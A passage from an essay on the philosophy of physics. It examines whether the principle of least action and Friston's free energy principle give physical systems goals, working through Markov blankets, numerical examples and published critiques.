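However, the starting velocity is a more reliable guide to the path than the end point. For ordinary forces, a starting position and velocity always fix a single path, but a start and a finish may not. For example, a ball in a frictionless bowl returns to the bottom after half a period whatever its starting speed, and no path takes it from the bottom to a point 10 centimetres up the side in that time. The same problem arises in Euler and Lagrange's version, where the high and low throws share a start, a destination and an energy. The angle of the throw determines which path is followed. If the destination were responsible for the path, it would be strange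 that it so often leaves the path undecided.

### The paths not taken

One path can have less action than the others without anyone comparing them, just as the lowest point in a valley is lower than the rest even if nobody has surveyed it. But the other points in the valley exist, while the ball never takes the other paths, and most of them would break the laws of motion if it did. It is fair to ask why a law about what does happen should involve them.

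Terekhovich answers that the other paths are real in a way. He distinguishes two levels of being, the possible and the actual. On the possible level, a thrown ball moves along all its possible histories at once. These histories combine, and only the result exists on the actual level, where we can observe it. Since the ball takes every path on the possible level, it doesn't have to foresee or choose one.

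Terekhovich takes this picture from the sum over paths in quantum mechanics and from Leibniz, who suggested that every possible thing strives to exist and that those with the greatest perfection, or "essence", succeed. He proposes that the action is a physical measure of a history's essence, and that the history with the most essence is the one that actually happens.

These two sources don't fit together well, because a history wins Leibniz's contest by its own merit, while Terekhovich himself says that all paths contribute equally to the quantum calculation. He also admits that essence and action can't be the same, since the real history doesn't always have the smallest action, but he doesn't say how to calculate one from the other. The proposal also makes no predictions beyond those of ordinary quantum mechanics. Still, although Terekhovich gives unrealised possibilities a large role, he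 ends by rejecting what he calls "the mystic economy of nature".

### Could the ball's own nature explain its path?

Salt is soluble even while it sits in a dry jar. Philosophers call a property like this a disposition. Dispositionalists hold that the world fundamentally consists of objects and their dispositions, and that the laws of nature follow from these dispositions. Dispositions are perhaps the closest lifeless matter comes to being directed at an outcome, since salt is disposed to dissolve even if it never does. If the principle of least action followed from dispositions, those who think nature has aims might take that as some support for their view.

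Katzav (2004), in *Dispositions and the Principle of Least Action*, argued that the principle is incompatible with dispositionalism. For a particle alone in space, with a certain mass, position and velocity, the principle compares the action of the path it will take with the actions of other paths it might have taken. So, according to Katzav, the principle presupposes that the same particle could have moved differently from the same start. But many dispositionalists believe that a particle's dispositions are essential to it. If they are right, the particle could have moved in only one way from that start.

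Katzav's second argument is that the principle of least action explains why things obey their equations of motion, and so why they have their dispositions. But dispositionalists hold that nothing is more fundamental than dispositions. Katzav foresaw the reply that we can also derive the principle from the equations. He answered that "not every deduction is an explanation", and that physicists usually derive the equations from the principle.

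Ellis (2005), in *Katzav on the limitations of dispositionalism*, replied that a more sophisticated dispositionalist can also count the whole world as a thing with an essence. On this view, obeying a principle of this kind is part of what it is to be a physical system, so every physical system is disposed to do it. Smart and Thébault, in *Dispositions and the Principle of Least Action Revisited* (2015), find this somewhat ad hoc, because we can still ask why the world has that essence. They prefer the philosopher Alexander Bird's reply that the principle requires the other paths to be only logically possible. This means that we can describe them without contradiction, even if the particle could not really have taken them.

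Even that may concede too much to Katzav. We can show that 7 is the only prime number between 5 and 11 by checking 6, 8, 9 and 10, without supposing that any of them could have been prime. Similarly, we can compare the real path with others without supposing that the particle could have followed them.

Smart and Thébault answer that we can't tell from physicists' habits what explains what in nature. Those habits also vary. David Hilbert reached the field equations of general relativity largely through an action principle, but Albert Einstein found them by different reasoning. Their answer seems right, though Smart and Thébault accept that it leaves the question of priority open. *Dispositions and the Least Action Principle* (2022) offers the dispositionalist another reply. It treats least action as part of the framework of classical mechanics and identifies the dispositions with the charges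 through which things interact.

Whoever is right, the debate gives little support to the idea that the ball has an aim. Katzav explicitly set final causes aside. The disposition that matters for a thrown ball is to accelerate downwards at 10 m/s², and the ball has that same disposition throughout its flight, whether it is going to land 6 metres away or 7.

### Nudging the ball

If the landing place were the ball's goal, the ball should still tend to reach it after a disturbance. The earlier high throw would land 6 metres away after 2 seconds. If a gust of wind adds 1 m/s to the ball's forward speed at the top of the flight, after 1 second, the ball lands 7 metres away because nothing in its later motion makes up for the gust.

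Hamilton's principle still applies to the second half of the flight, but only if we change the end point to 7 metres, because the ball did not end up at the point we first chose.

We could instead keep the end point at 6 metres and include the gust in the potential energy. The principle then gives a different throw, with a forward speed of 2.5 m/s. The ball covers 2.5 metres in the first second and 3.5 metres in the next, when the gust pushes it. It sets off more slowly because we asked which throw would land at 6 metres in that wind, not because it expected the gust. A ball already thrown at 3 m/s doesn't slow down to match this throw.

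Suppose the same gust hits a small drone, instead of the ball, that has instructions to land at the 6-metre mark. Its sensors register the extra speed, its motors slow it down, and it lands at 6 metres. We don't have to change our description of where it is going.

Stern discusses a criterion by the systems theorist Gerd Sommerhoff that captures this difference. To reach a goal, a system must match its actions to what its surroundings do, and it needs a mechanism to produce that match because other combinations were possible. The drone's motors have to cancel the effect of the gust. They could have pushed in any direction, so the drone needs sensors and a control circuit to make them push the right way. The ball has no motors or anything else that could cancel the effect of a gust.

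The drone also obeys the laws of mechanics. If we include its battery, its motors and every molecule of the surrounding air, the motion of the whole system has stationary action, just as the ball's flight does. Since the principle of least action holds for both the drone, which keeps to its destination, and the ball, which doesn't, it isn't what gives the drone its goal, if it has one.

A defender of aims could say that we have picked the wrong goal. Perhaps the ball's goal is to follow a path of stationary action, wherever it lands. It does persist in this, because however we knock it, its path from then on is again one of stationary action.

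The ball's supposed goal fails Nagel's test, which requires a change that the system has to compensate for. No change could take the ball away from this goal, because the goal only restates the law of motion. A bacterium can swim the wrong way and a thermostat can stick, but a ball can't violate the principle of least action.

### Laws about whole histories

The principle of least action, or something like it, may still be more basic than the equations of motion. Smart and Thébault distinguish instantaneous laws, which take the state of a system at one time and give its state at the next, from "atemporal" laws, which apply to a whole sequence of states. We usually imagine that each state of the universe is computed from the one before. Terekhovich mentions the physicist Ken Wharton, who asks whether the universe's whole history might instead be determined at once. A fundamental law would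 then allow some complete histories and rule out others. The equivalence of the two formulations does not exclude this possibility.

On such a view, the earlier and later parts of a history constrain each other, which gives no reason to call the later parts the final cause, or goal, of the earlier ones. Similarly, the three angles of a triangle on a flat surface must add up to 180 degrees, so any two of them fix the third, but we don't say that the third angle is the goal of the other two.

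A goal also has to differ from a starting point, but the start and end of a motion play the same role in Hamilton's principle. If we film a ball flying through a vacuum and run the film backwards, the reversed flight has the same action and also obeys the principle. If the landing place was the goal of the first flight, the thrower's hand must be the goal of the second. The principle gives no reason to call either end of the flight the goal.

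The marks of goal-directedness are hard to apply to the universe as a whole. Plasticity requires different starting points, and the universe has had only one. Persistence requires disturbances, and nothing outside the universe could disturb it. Even if we compare other possible universes that obey the same law, least action does not favour any particular final state, because it connects any beginning and end we specify, if a path between them exists.

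If physicists found a law requiring every possible universe to end in the same state, however it began, such a universe would at least be plastic, and it would be reasonable to ask whether it had a goal. Hamilton's principle has no such requirement, so it gives neither the ball nor the universe a goal.

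## What does the free energy principle say?

The free energy principle deals with systems that have friction and random noise, and that settle into a range of typical states and stay near them. Hamilton's principle handles such systems badly. The free energy principle describes them as if their internal states held beliefs about their surroundings. The derivation has only a few steps, but each needs its own assumption.

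### From brains to things

Friston and two colleagues proposed the principle in 2006 as a theory of the brain, and *The free-energy principle* (Friston, 2010) presented it as an account of action, perception and learning. A brain receives signals from the eyes and skin but has no direct access to their causes. To stay alive, an animal must avoid very unusual signals, such as those that come with a body temperature of 45 degrees. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of a signal's probability, measures how unusual the signal is. A signal with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9 nats.

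An animal can't easily calculate the surprisal of its own signals. In 2009, *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* traced the difficulty to the need to account for every unknown cause that might have produced a signal. Free energy is easier to calculate and is never smaller than surprisal, so an animal can keep its surprisal low by keeping its free energy low.

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, extended the idea far beyond brains. The earlier argument was that living things must minimise free energy, because otherwise their sensory states would spread out without limit and they would cease to exist. Friston found this somewhat tautological and reversed it to say that "any system that exists will appear to minimize free energy". The reversed claim doesn't require anything to calculate free energy, and it isn't limited to living things.

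By 2019 the principle had become a general physics. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, Friston (2019) attempted a theory of every "thing" that we can tell apart from other things, from subatomic particles to people. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) set out the derivation more briefly. They ask, "if things exist, what must they do?", whereas many biological theories try to explain what things must do in order to exist.

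### Flow and noise

The derivation starts from what physicists call a Langevin equation, in which a state changes at a rate equal to a flow plus noise:

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + ω.

The flow *f*(*x*) is the rate at which the state would change at *x* without the noise ω. For example, a glass bead about 4 micrometres across might sit in a tiny hollow under water. Water drags so strongly on something this small that the bead creeps towards the bottom instead of swinging back and forth like the ball in the bowl. Its speed is proportional to its distance from the bottom. If *x* is its position in micrometres, measured from the bottom, and time is in seconds, a hollow of the right shape gives a flow of −*x*. Water molecules also keep knocking the bead about. In each short time d*t* they add a random displacement with variance 2Γ d*t*, where Γ is about 0.1 for a bead of this size.

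This step assumes that the flow does not change with time and that the noise changes much faster than the state, so one knock does not help predict the next. It also assumes that the knocks follow a bell curve and are equally strong everywhere. These assumptions are ordinary for a bead in water but less safe in biology. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that biological fluctuations are often smooth because other slow processes produce them, and they have a version of the derivation for smooth noise.

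The next assumption is that the system has a steady state. The bead drifts towards the bottom while the noise spreads out its possible positions, and after a few seconds the two effects balance. The bead still moves, but the chance of finding it at any place no longer changes. Those chances follow a bell curve centred on the bottom, with variance Γ, so the bead is usually within about a third of a micrometre of the bottom. No organism is in a steady state for ever. *Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021) points out that a steady state is an approximation that holds over some chosen period, such as the 24 hours of a daily rhythm.

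Given a steady state, we can write the flow in terms of probabilities. The surprisal of finding the bead at *x* is *x*²/2Γ plus a constant, and its slope is *x*/Γ. Multiplying the slope by −Γ gives −*x*, the original flow. So the bead drifts down the slope of the surprisal, towards more probable places. In more than one dimension, the flow can also have a part that circulates among equally probable states. Friston compares the combined motion to walking up a winding mountain path.

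We worked out the probabilities from the flow, so the bottom is the most probable place only because the bead drifts there. This is why the bead seems to prefer probable places when we describe its motion this way.

### Drawing the boundary

The next step separates a thing from its surroundings by dividing all the states into four groups: internal, sensory, active and external. In a single cell, the internal states are the chemistry inside it, the sensory states are those of its surface, and the active states are those of the protein filaments under the surface that move the cell. Everything else is external. In the simplest version, external states directly influence only sensory states, and internal states directly influence only active states.

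The sensory and active states together form the Markov blanket, a term from the statistics of networks. Its defining property is that, once we know the state *b* of the blanket, the internal state μ gives us no further information about the external state η:

*p*(η, μ | *b*) = *p*(η | *b*) *p*(μ | *b*).

Suppose two rooms share a wall, and heat can pass between them only through that wall. Their temperatures tend to rise and fall together. In the ideal case, once we know the wall's temperature, also knowing one room's temperature doesn't help us guess the other's.

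Even if the inside and the outside affect each other only through the boundary, they are not necessarily statistically independent given the boundary's state at a steady state. To ensure that they are, Friston and colleagues have to restrict the circulating part of the flow. Whether real systems meet these conditions is disputed.

The theory also defines a "thing" as whatever has a Markov blanket. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's definition of agency requires an agent to produce its own boundary, but a Markov blanket is a statistical pattern, and how it arose doesn't matter.

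### Reading a belief off the inside

An example with made-up numbers shows how an internal state can encode a belief about an external one. Let the external state η have mean 0 and variance 1. The blanket state *b* equals η plus noise of variance 1, so *b* has variance 2. Given *b*, the internal state μ has mean *b*/2 and variance 1/2.

Overall, the inside and the outside have a correlation of 0.5. At moments when *b* is 2, both average 1, but their deviations from 1 are unrelated, so *b* is a Markov blanket. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) shows that for bell-curve statistics like these, having a blanket means that the entry linking inside and outside in the inverse of the covariance matrix is zero.

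Now suppose that *b* is 2 and we want to estimate η. Half the variance of *b* comes from outside and half from noise, so the best estimate is half of *b*, which is 1. The correct belief about the outside given *b* is a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1/2, which measures the remaining uncertainty. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2022) explains that "belief" here means a probability distribution, not an opinion that could be true or false.

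The average internal state for a given *b* is also *b*/2, so if we read the internal state as an estimate of η, it is right on average. Da Costa and colleagues therefore assign a belief to each internal state. In this example, the belief assigned to μ is a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1/2. When μ is at its average of 1, the belief is correct. But the internal state supplies only the mean, and whoever has worked out the statistics of the whole system supplies the variance.

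This step needs a map from the average internal state to the average external state. Such a map exists only if blanket states that imply different average external states also imply different average internal states. This condition is easy to meet when the inside and the outside are each described by one number. If the internal state averaged 10*b*, we would divide it by 20 to get the estimate. If it averaged −*b*/100, we would multiply by −50. Any internal state whose average varies linearly with *b* would do, including the length of a metal rod that expands as the wall gets warmer.

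The map can fail if the inside is too simple. If the blanket has two readings and the inside responds only to their sum, it can't distinguish readings of 2 and 0 from readings of 0 and 2, even if the two cases correspond to different conditions outside. Friston and colleagues therefore limit their basic version to things with more internal states than sensory ones.

It can also fail if the inside does not respond at all. A good thermostat keeps the air in a room near 20 degrees whatever the temperature of the wall, so the air temperature carries no information about the room next door. The heater's output does carry some, because it rises as the wall gets colder, so there is a map if we count the heater among the internal states. But the air in an unheated room has such a map on its own, although there is much less reason to say that the unheated room has a goal.

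Another oddity, which Friston and colleagues note themselves, is that the account still works if we swap the labels "internal" and "external". In the example, the two sides have exactly the same statistics, so the outside encodes a belief about the inside just as well as the inside encodes one about the outside.

Pearson (2026) stresses in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* that the inside can be read as inferring the outside only if all three conditions hold: a steady state, a blanket and a smooth map.

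### Surprisal plus mismatch

Variational free energy combines the surprisal of the blanket state with the error in the encoded belief:

*F* = −ln *p*(*b*) + *D*.

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the encoded belief is the correct one and positive otherwise, so free energy is never smaller than surprisal.

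When *b* is 2, its surprisal is ½ ln(4π) + 1, or about 2.27 nats. The mismatch is (μ − 1)². An internal state of 1 therefore has a free energy of about 2.27, and an internal state of 0 has about 3.27.

To get these numbers we used the correct belief, which an animal is supposed to lack. But we can also calculate free energy using only the encoded belief and a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over causes and their effects, here over η and *b*. This calculation splits free energy into complexity and inaccuracy. Complexity is how far the encoded belief departs from what we would expect before any reading, and inaccuracy is how badly the belief accounts for the reading.

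| Internal state | Complexity (nats) | Inaccuracy (nats) | Free energy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 3.17 | 3.27 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 2.27 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 1.17 | 3.27 |

An internal state of 0 means ignoring the reading, and a state of 2 means treating it as exact even though half its variance is noise. The best state lies between the two.

The name comes from a third way of writing the same quantity, as an average energy minus an entropy, which is the form free energy takes in thermodynamics. But the two are different quantities. The entropy here measures the uncertainty of the encoded belief about the outside, not the physical disorder of the inside.

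Definitions of free energy also vary a little. Da Costa and colleagues add the surprisal of the internal state, which in this example raises the free energy to 2.84 when the internal state is 1 and to 4.84 when it is 0. The minimum stays in the same place because the most likely internal state is also the one that encodes the correct belief.

In one system with the statistics of the example, the internal state μ moves at a rate of *b* − 2μ, plus noise. The slope of the free energy with respect to μ is 2μ − *b*. So, apart from the noise, the internal state minimises free energy by moving down this slope until it reaches *b*/2. The same equation could describe the inside updating its belief about the outside, or a room warming up until it reaches a certain fraction of its wall's temperature. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) calls the principle a descriptive equivalence, an as-if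 formulation that recasts physical motion in terms of inference.

In their 2022 derivation, Friston and colleagues assign a belief only to the most likely internal state and define that belief as the correct one, so the mismatch is zero by definition and free energy equals surprisal. In ordinary statistics, by contrast, the data are fixed, so their surprisal is fixed too, and an analyst can lower the free energy only by reducing the mismatch. Friston and colleagues point out this difference and ask whether their talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing". They reply that the most likely paths of such a system solve the same equations as a Bayesian filter, a method that engineers use to track things they cannot observe directly. This makes the resemblance exact, but it does not settle whether every system that obeys those equations is making inferences, as a filter does.

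Changes inside the system can remove the mismatch, but only a change in *b* can lower its surprisal. The role of the active states is to change *b*. If they brought it back from 2 to 0, its surprisal would fall from 2.27 to 1.27 nats. Active inference describes perception and action together as minimising free energy in these two ways. Da Costa and colleagues show that the active states then look like a controller that returns the system to a set point, much as a thermostat does.

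The set point is the most probable state. Da Costa and colleagues interpret the steady state as the agent's "preferences or goal", so for them a system's goal is whatever is usual for it. This raises Bedau's problem of the faulty thermostat, because whatever temperature the faulty thermostat usually held would count as its goal.

### Paths instead of states

Many things biologists study, such as growing embryos, are not in a steady state. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) drops the steady-state assumption by assigning probabilities to whole paths.

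For the bead, the flow is −*x*, so the noise needed to produce a given path is d*x*/d*t* + *x* at each moment. Large knocks are less likely than small ones. Adding up the surprisal of all the knocks along the path gives the stochastic action:

*A* = ∫ (d*x*/d*t* + *x*)² / 4Γ d*t*.

The table compares some paths that start 1 micrometre from the bottom and last for 1 second, with Γ equal to 0.1.

| Path of the bead | Final distance from the bottom (micrometres) | Stochastic action (nats) |
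|---|---|---|
| Drifts without noise | 0.37 | 0 |
| Moves at a steady speed to the bottom | 0 | 0.83 |
| Stays where it is | 1 | 2.5 |
| Climbs at a steady speed | 2 | 15.8 |

An action of 2.5 means the bead is about a twelfth as likely to stay very close to its starting place as it is to stay equally close to the noiseless path.

The full formula has another term, which depends on whether the flow brings neighbouring paths together or spreads them apart. This term is the same for every path the bead can take, so leaving it out changes nothing in that case, but it can matter for more complicated flows. Friston and colleagues leave it out for simplicity in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, and note that this is safe only over short times or when there is very little noise.

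The rest of the argument is much as before. If the inside and outside influence each other only through the blanket, then their paths are independent once we know the blanket's path and the starting states. For each blanket path there is a most likely internal path, which Friston and colleagues treat as encoding a belief about the external path. Here they conjecture that the map exists, because almost all maps between such large collections of paths are one-to-one. They also argue that noise averages out in large things, which therefore follow paths of least action. They then distinguish several kinds of particle and describe some of them in terms of expected free energy, a related quantity for future paths.

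The path of least action in this theory is the system's flow without noise. This is true by definition, because we built the action by squaring the departures from the flow, and a path with no departures has an action of zero. So we can't use the principle to predict where the bead will go unless we already know its flow.

If we put the bead on top of a tiny bump instead of in a hollow, the flow is +*x*, and the path of least action takes the bead further and further from its resting place at the top. The principle holds as well here as it does in the hollow, where the path of least action leads to a resting place.

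### Two kinds of action

Mechanical action and stochastic action are different quantities. Mechanical action has units of joule-seconds, while stochastic action is a pure number because it is the logarithm of a probability.

Friston's 2019 monograph brings them closer together. If we multiply out the square in the stochastic action, one of the terms is (d*x*/d*t*)²/4Γ. This looks like kinetic energy, ½*mv*², with 1/2Γ in place of the mass, so Friston says that the noise strength plays the role of an inverse mass. He uses Planck's constant to convert the units, and recovers classical mechanics in the limit where the noise vanishes.

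But this "mass" is different from the mass we would find by weighing the bead. For a bead in water, Γ depends on the temperature, the water's viscosity and the bead's size. A hollow bead and a solid one of the same size have the same Γ, although the solid one is heavier.

The two principles also differ in that mechanical action need only be stationary, whereas the noiseless path has the least stochastic action, which is built from a square and so can never be negative. A bead lying at the bottom of its hollow has a stochastic action of zero, the minimum, but the ball at rest in its frictionless bowl did not always have the least mechanical action. The stochastic action therefore singles out the resting place, which the mechanical action did not, but only because we included friction in the flow.

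The end point matters most to the question of goals. Without a fixed end point, Hamilton's principle would give the wrong answer for most throws. If we required only that a ball leave the ground and that its action over the next 2 seconds be stationary, only a throw at 20 m/s would qualify. That throw puts the ball at the top of its flight, 20 metres up, after 2 seconds.

For the stochastic action, we need only the bead's starting place. We can also fix where it ends, but then we are asking how it most likely got there. Suppose the bead must start 1 micrometre from the bottom and be back at that point after 1 second. The path with the least action now dips to 0.89 micrometres and climbs back, with an action of 2.31. Random knocks rarely return the bead to its starting place. This is its most likely path when they do, and it doesn't mean that the bead was trying to get back.

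Both principles also need further details before they can be used to predict what a particular system will do. Friston and colleagues remark that no one can learn how to throw a ball from the principle of least action. We need the right Lagrangian to predict a particular flight, and the right generative model to predict how a particular organism behaves.

Hamilton's principle seemed to involve a purpose because it required a fixed end point. The free energy principle doesn't require one, but systems still look goal-directed under it because their usual states count as preferred and their internal states count as beliefs. Internal states count as beliefs only if the system has a Markov blanket.

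## Do simple systems have the boundary the principle needs?

In the earlier example, the internal and external states both averaged 1 whenever the blanket state *b* was 2, and their deviations from 1 were unrelated. Suppose instead that the deviations had a correlation of 0.5. If the internal state were then 2, the best estimate of the external state would be 1.5 instead of 1. The internal state would carry information about the external state that the boundary's present state lacked. Free energy would still be an upper bound on surprisal, as Pearson notes, but we could no longer interpret the internal state as inferring the external state from evidence at the boundary.

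The two rooms that share a wall are independent, given the wall's temperature, only in the ideal case. Now put heating pipes in the wall, and measure each temperature as a departure from its usual value. Each room drifts towards the wall's temperature *b*, while the wall drifts back to its usual temperature whatever the rooms do:

d*x*/d*t* = *b* − *x*,  d*y*/d*t* = *b* − *y*,  d*b*/d*t* = −*b*,

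with equally strong random noise added to each. In the steady state, the rooms' temperatures have a correlation of 0.33. If we know the wall's present temperature, the correlation falls only to 0.2. The wall may have been hot an hour ago and cooled since, in which case both rooms could still be warm.

Heat flowing from the rooms into the wall has the opposite effect. If one room is warm but the wall is at its usual temperature, the other room is probably cool. The two effects cancel when the rooms act on the wall exactly as strongly as it acts on them and the noise is equal everywhere. The wall's present temperature makes the rooms independent only in that case.

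### The primordial soup

In *Life as we know it*, Friston argued that a blanket is almost inevitable wherever forces act only over short distances, because distant parts can then affect each other only through the parts between them. He illustrated this by simulating a "primordial soup" of 128 particles, each with a position and three chemical variables that fluctuated chaotically. Particles less than one unit apart affected each other's chemistry. They repelled each other strongly at close range and attracted each other more weakly when their chemistry was synchronised. A pull towards the centre kept the soup together. Friston also stopped a randomly chosen third of the particles from influencing the chemistry of the others.

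Friston borrowed a rule for finding the blanket from the statistics of networks. Suppose that in a doctor's model, smoking causes lung disease, and both lung disease and colds cause coughing. The blanket of lung disease consists of its causes (smoking), its effects (coughing) and the other causes of those effects (colds). Once we know these three, nothing else in the model helps us guess whether a patient has the disease.

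In the soup, Friston counted two particles as connected if they had interacted during the last 256 seconds of a 2,048-second run. The eight particles that scored highest on a measure of connectedness became the inside. Under the rule, 38 others then formed the blanket and the remaining 82 were outside. The result looked rather like a cell, with the internal particles close together and the blanket around them.

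Friston next tested whether he could predict the external particles' movements from the internal particles. As a control, he ran the same analysis with the external movements reversed in time. Five of the 82 external particles beat the best score in the control. Friston put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.00052, but that is the probability of six or more such successes, and for five or more it is about 0.003. The best-predicted particle was the one farthest away. In another test, he stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours' chemistry, and the structure fell apart within 512 seconds.

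The simulation shows that short-range forces can produce a cluster with a layer around it. It doesn't show that the layer is a Markov blanket, because Friston identified it from the pattern of contacts without checking whether the inside and outside were independent given the layer's state. The doctor's rule works for networks without loops, but the soup has many. The successful predictions show only a correlation, and they used internal activity up to 16 seconds after each movement as well as before it. The cluster's breakup isn't surprising either, since its particles attracted each other only when their chemistry was synchronized.

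### Steps that do not follow

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) tests the 2013 argument on systems with one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. The sensory and active variables form the blanket. In one system, the external and internal variables never act on each other directly, but they still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the blanket. In another, they do act on each other directly but are independent given the blanket. So neither the absence of direct influence nor independence given the blanket implies the other.

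The argument can fail even when both conditions hold. Friston claimed that internal and active states always move as if reducing free energy, for some belief that depends only on the internal state. In one counterexample, the active variable *a* pushes the external variable, and there are no other interactions. The best estimate of the external variable is *a*/4. The internal variable interacts with nothing, so a belief that depends on it alone can't match this estimate as *a* changes.

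In another example, the four variables form a chain and Friston's equations do hold, but they also hold for a belief that never changes. The correct belief about the external variable has a mean of half the sensory variable. A belief whose mean is always 10 also satisfies the equations, even though its mismatch with the correct belief is 50 nats when the sensory variable is 0.

Later versions of the theory avoid these counterexamples by tying the belief to the most likely internal state for each blanket state. Biehl and colleagues answer that the blanket alone determines this most likely internal state, so it isn't clear why we should attribute the belief to the internal states rather than the blanket.

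Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, conceded that a lack of direct contact does not generally produce a blanket. They replied that the principle applies only to systems that have both a blanket and this lack of contact, which early papers had failed to make explicit. They also described a family of such systems, in which no flow circulates between the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other.

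This reply protects the principle, but accepting it means dropping the claim that made the soup interesting, which was that short-range forces guarantee a blanket. Without that guarantee, we can't assume that a droplet or a pebble has one.

### How special must a system be?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, looked for the required conditions in simple linear systems, whose parts return to rest on their own and influence each other weakly. They found that most such systems have no exact blanket, but the inside and outside can be nearly independent once the blanket's state is known. For example, if one sensory and one active variable each push both the inside and the outside at a tenth of the rate at which the parts return to rest, their formula gives a remaining correlation between inside and outside of about 0.005.

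The circulating flow is a bigger problem than the leftover correlation, because the flow is proportional to the strength of the pushes, while the correlation depends on their products. To remove the flow between all four groups of states, any two groups that push on each other must do so equally. The groups must also form a chain, from external to sensory to active to internal. Sensory states in this chain can't act directly on internal states, so it is odd to call them sensory. Friston and colleagues allow some circulation, for example between internal and active states, but Aguilera and colleagues found similar difficulties with that version.

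They point out that living things depend on unequal exchanges with their surroundings. A bacterium, for example, takes in food and puts out waste. A pebble at the same temperature as the ground exchanges heat with it equally in both directions, so on this point the pebble may fit the principle better than the bacterium does.

Even where the conditions hold, the derivation uses the average rate of change over all the moments when the blanket is in a given state, and this average can misrepresent how the system moves. The earlier internal state μ, for example, changed at a rate of *b* − 2μ. When *b* is 2, μ averages 1, so its average rate of change is zero. But as *b* drifts back towards 0, the average internal state falls with it, which the average rate at *b* = 2 does not show. When Aguilera and colleagues simulated a system with two external and two internal variables, the path they calculated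 from such averages wandered off at random, unlike the true path.

By then, Friston had limited the claim to a resemblance to inference that emerges only on average. Aguilera and colleagues compared this to saying that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which tells us little about what one animal will do. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) agreed that earlier papers were ambiguous about this flow, but argued that the critics had misinterpreted surprisal and free energy, especially their slopes and minima.

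### Weak blankets and whole histories

Defenders can also accept approximate blankets, which makes having a blanket a matter of degree. Dalton Sakthivadivel proposed in 2022 that large systems with few direct connections have "weak" Markov blankets. A leftover correlation of 0.005 is small enough to ignore for many purposes. But many weak links can add up, so we need a standard for how much dependence is too much.

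A more radical answer is to replace states with paths. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, explain that if we know the boundary's whole history, we can treat that history as a known force acting on two separate systems. The two rooms were correlated because we knew only the heated wall's present temperature, and they are independent once we know its complete temperature history.

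This works only if each part of the boundary responds to just one side, as when external states act only on sensory states and internal states act only on active states. If both rooms warmed the same part of the wall, an unexpected rise in its temperature would be evidence about both rooms, so they would remain statistically dependent even given a complete record of the wall's temperature.

Blankets of this kind are easy to find, which makes them less informative. An arbitrary parcel of water in a stream has one, and Beck and Ramstead themselves observe that every microscopic element has one at every moment.

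### Blankets in models and in the world

In 2022 Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, whose argument Pearson summarises, distinguished two meanings of "Markov blanket". The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the first, in which a blanket is a set of variables in a statistical model. In a doctor's model, smoking, coughing and colds may form the blanket of lung disease, but they are not a physical boundary around it. If the doctor adds asbestos as another cause, the blanket changes without any physical change in the patient.

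Friston's blanket also limits what can influence what, as a cell's membrane does. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature on the free energy principle confuses it with Pearl's blanket. We can find Pearl's blanket by studying probabilities, but to find a physical boundary we have to study how things act on each other. Biehl and colleagues' counterexamples show that a system can have one without the other.

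### Testing spots that divide

In an October 2026 study, Pearson looked for a statistical blanket in simulated chemical spots that behave a little like organisms. The simulation used the Gray–Scott model, which describes two chemicals spreading across a surface. One, the substrate, is steadily supplied. The other, the activator, uses the substrate to make more of itself and also decays. At suitable rates, the activator forms round spots that grow, divide, compete for substrate and die. Pearson ran the model on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points, where a typical spot had a radius of about 20 points, and collected 96,315 observations of spots from one long run.

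For each spot, Pearson compared the average amount of activator in the core with the average in a ring just outside and found a correlation of −0.24. The candidate blanket was the net flow of the two chemicals across the spot's edge. Controlling for this flow weakened the correlation only to −0.19, and 2,500 shorter runs gave similar results.

Pearson also used mutual information, which detects both linear and nonlinear dependence. The mutual information between the two sides rose from 0.075 to 0.130 nats once the flow was known. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so if the flow is fixed, a change on one side must come with a change on the other. Using the concentrations at the edge instead of the flow lowered the mutual information, but only to 0.061 nats.

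Pearson then added a band of the surrounding chemicals to the blanket and measured how much the inside still depended on what lay beyond the band. For comparison, Pearson repeated this with disks of the same size in places without a spot.

| Width of band (grid points) | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence for spots (nats) | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Dependence for empty disks (nats) | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

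The values below zero are estimation noise. A band slightly thicker than a spot's radius works as a blanket, but the empty disks also have blankets, and theirs are thinner. If having a blanket were enough to make something an agent, every empty disk of this size would be an agent too.

The thin boundaries' failure doesn't show that the spots lack agency, either. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's definition of agency doesn't require statistical independence across the agent's boundary. We would still have good reason to call a bacterium an agent if it failed Pearson's test. The result only rules out the argument that the spots are agents because their edges are Markov blankets.

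Pearson's use of averages for the inside and outside doesn't weaken the negative result much, since averaging can hide a dependence but can't create one. A bigger limitation is that the test considers only a single moment, so it doesn't rule out a blanket made of whole histories. Friston's derivation also assumes random noise, which the simulated chemistry lacks.

Pearson calculated a variational free energy for the spots anyway. Averaged over 689 divisions, it rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as one might expect if the spots were regulating their own life cycle. But a simple measure of how much a spot's profile differed from the average followed almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93.

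### Finding boundaries that move

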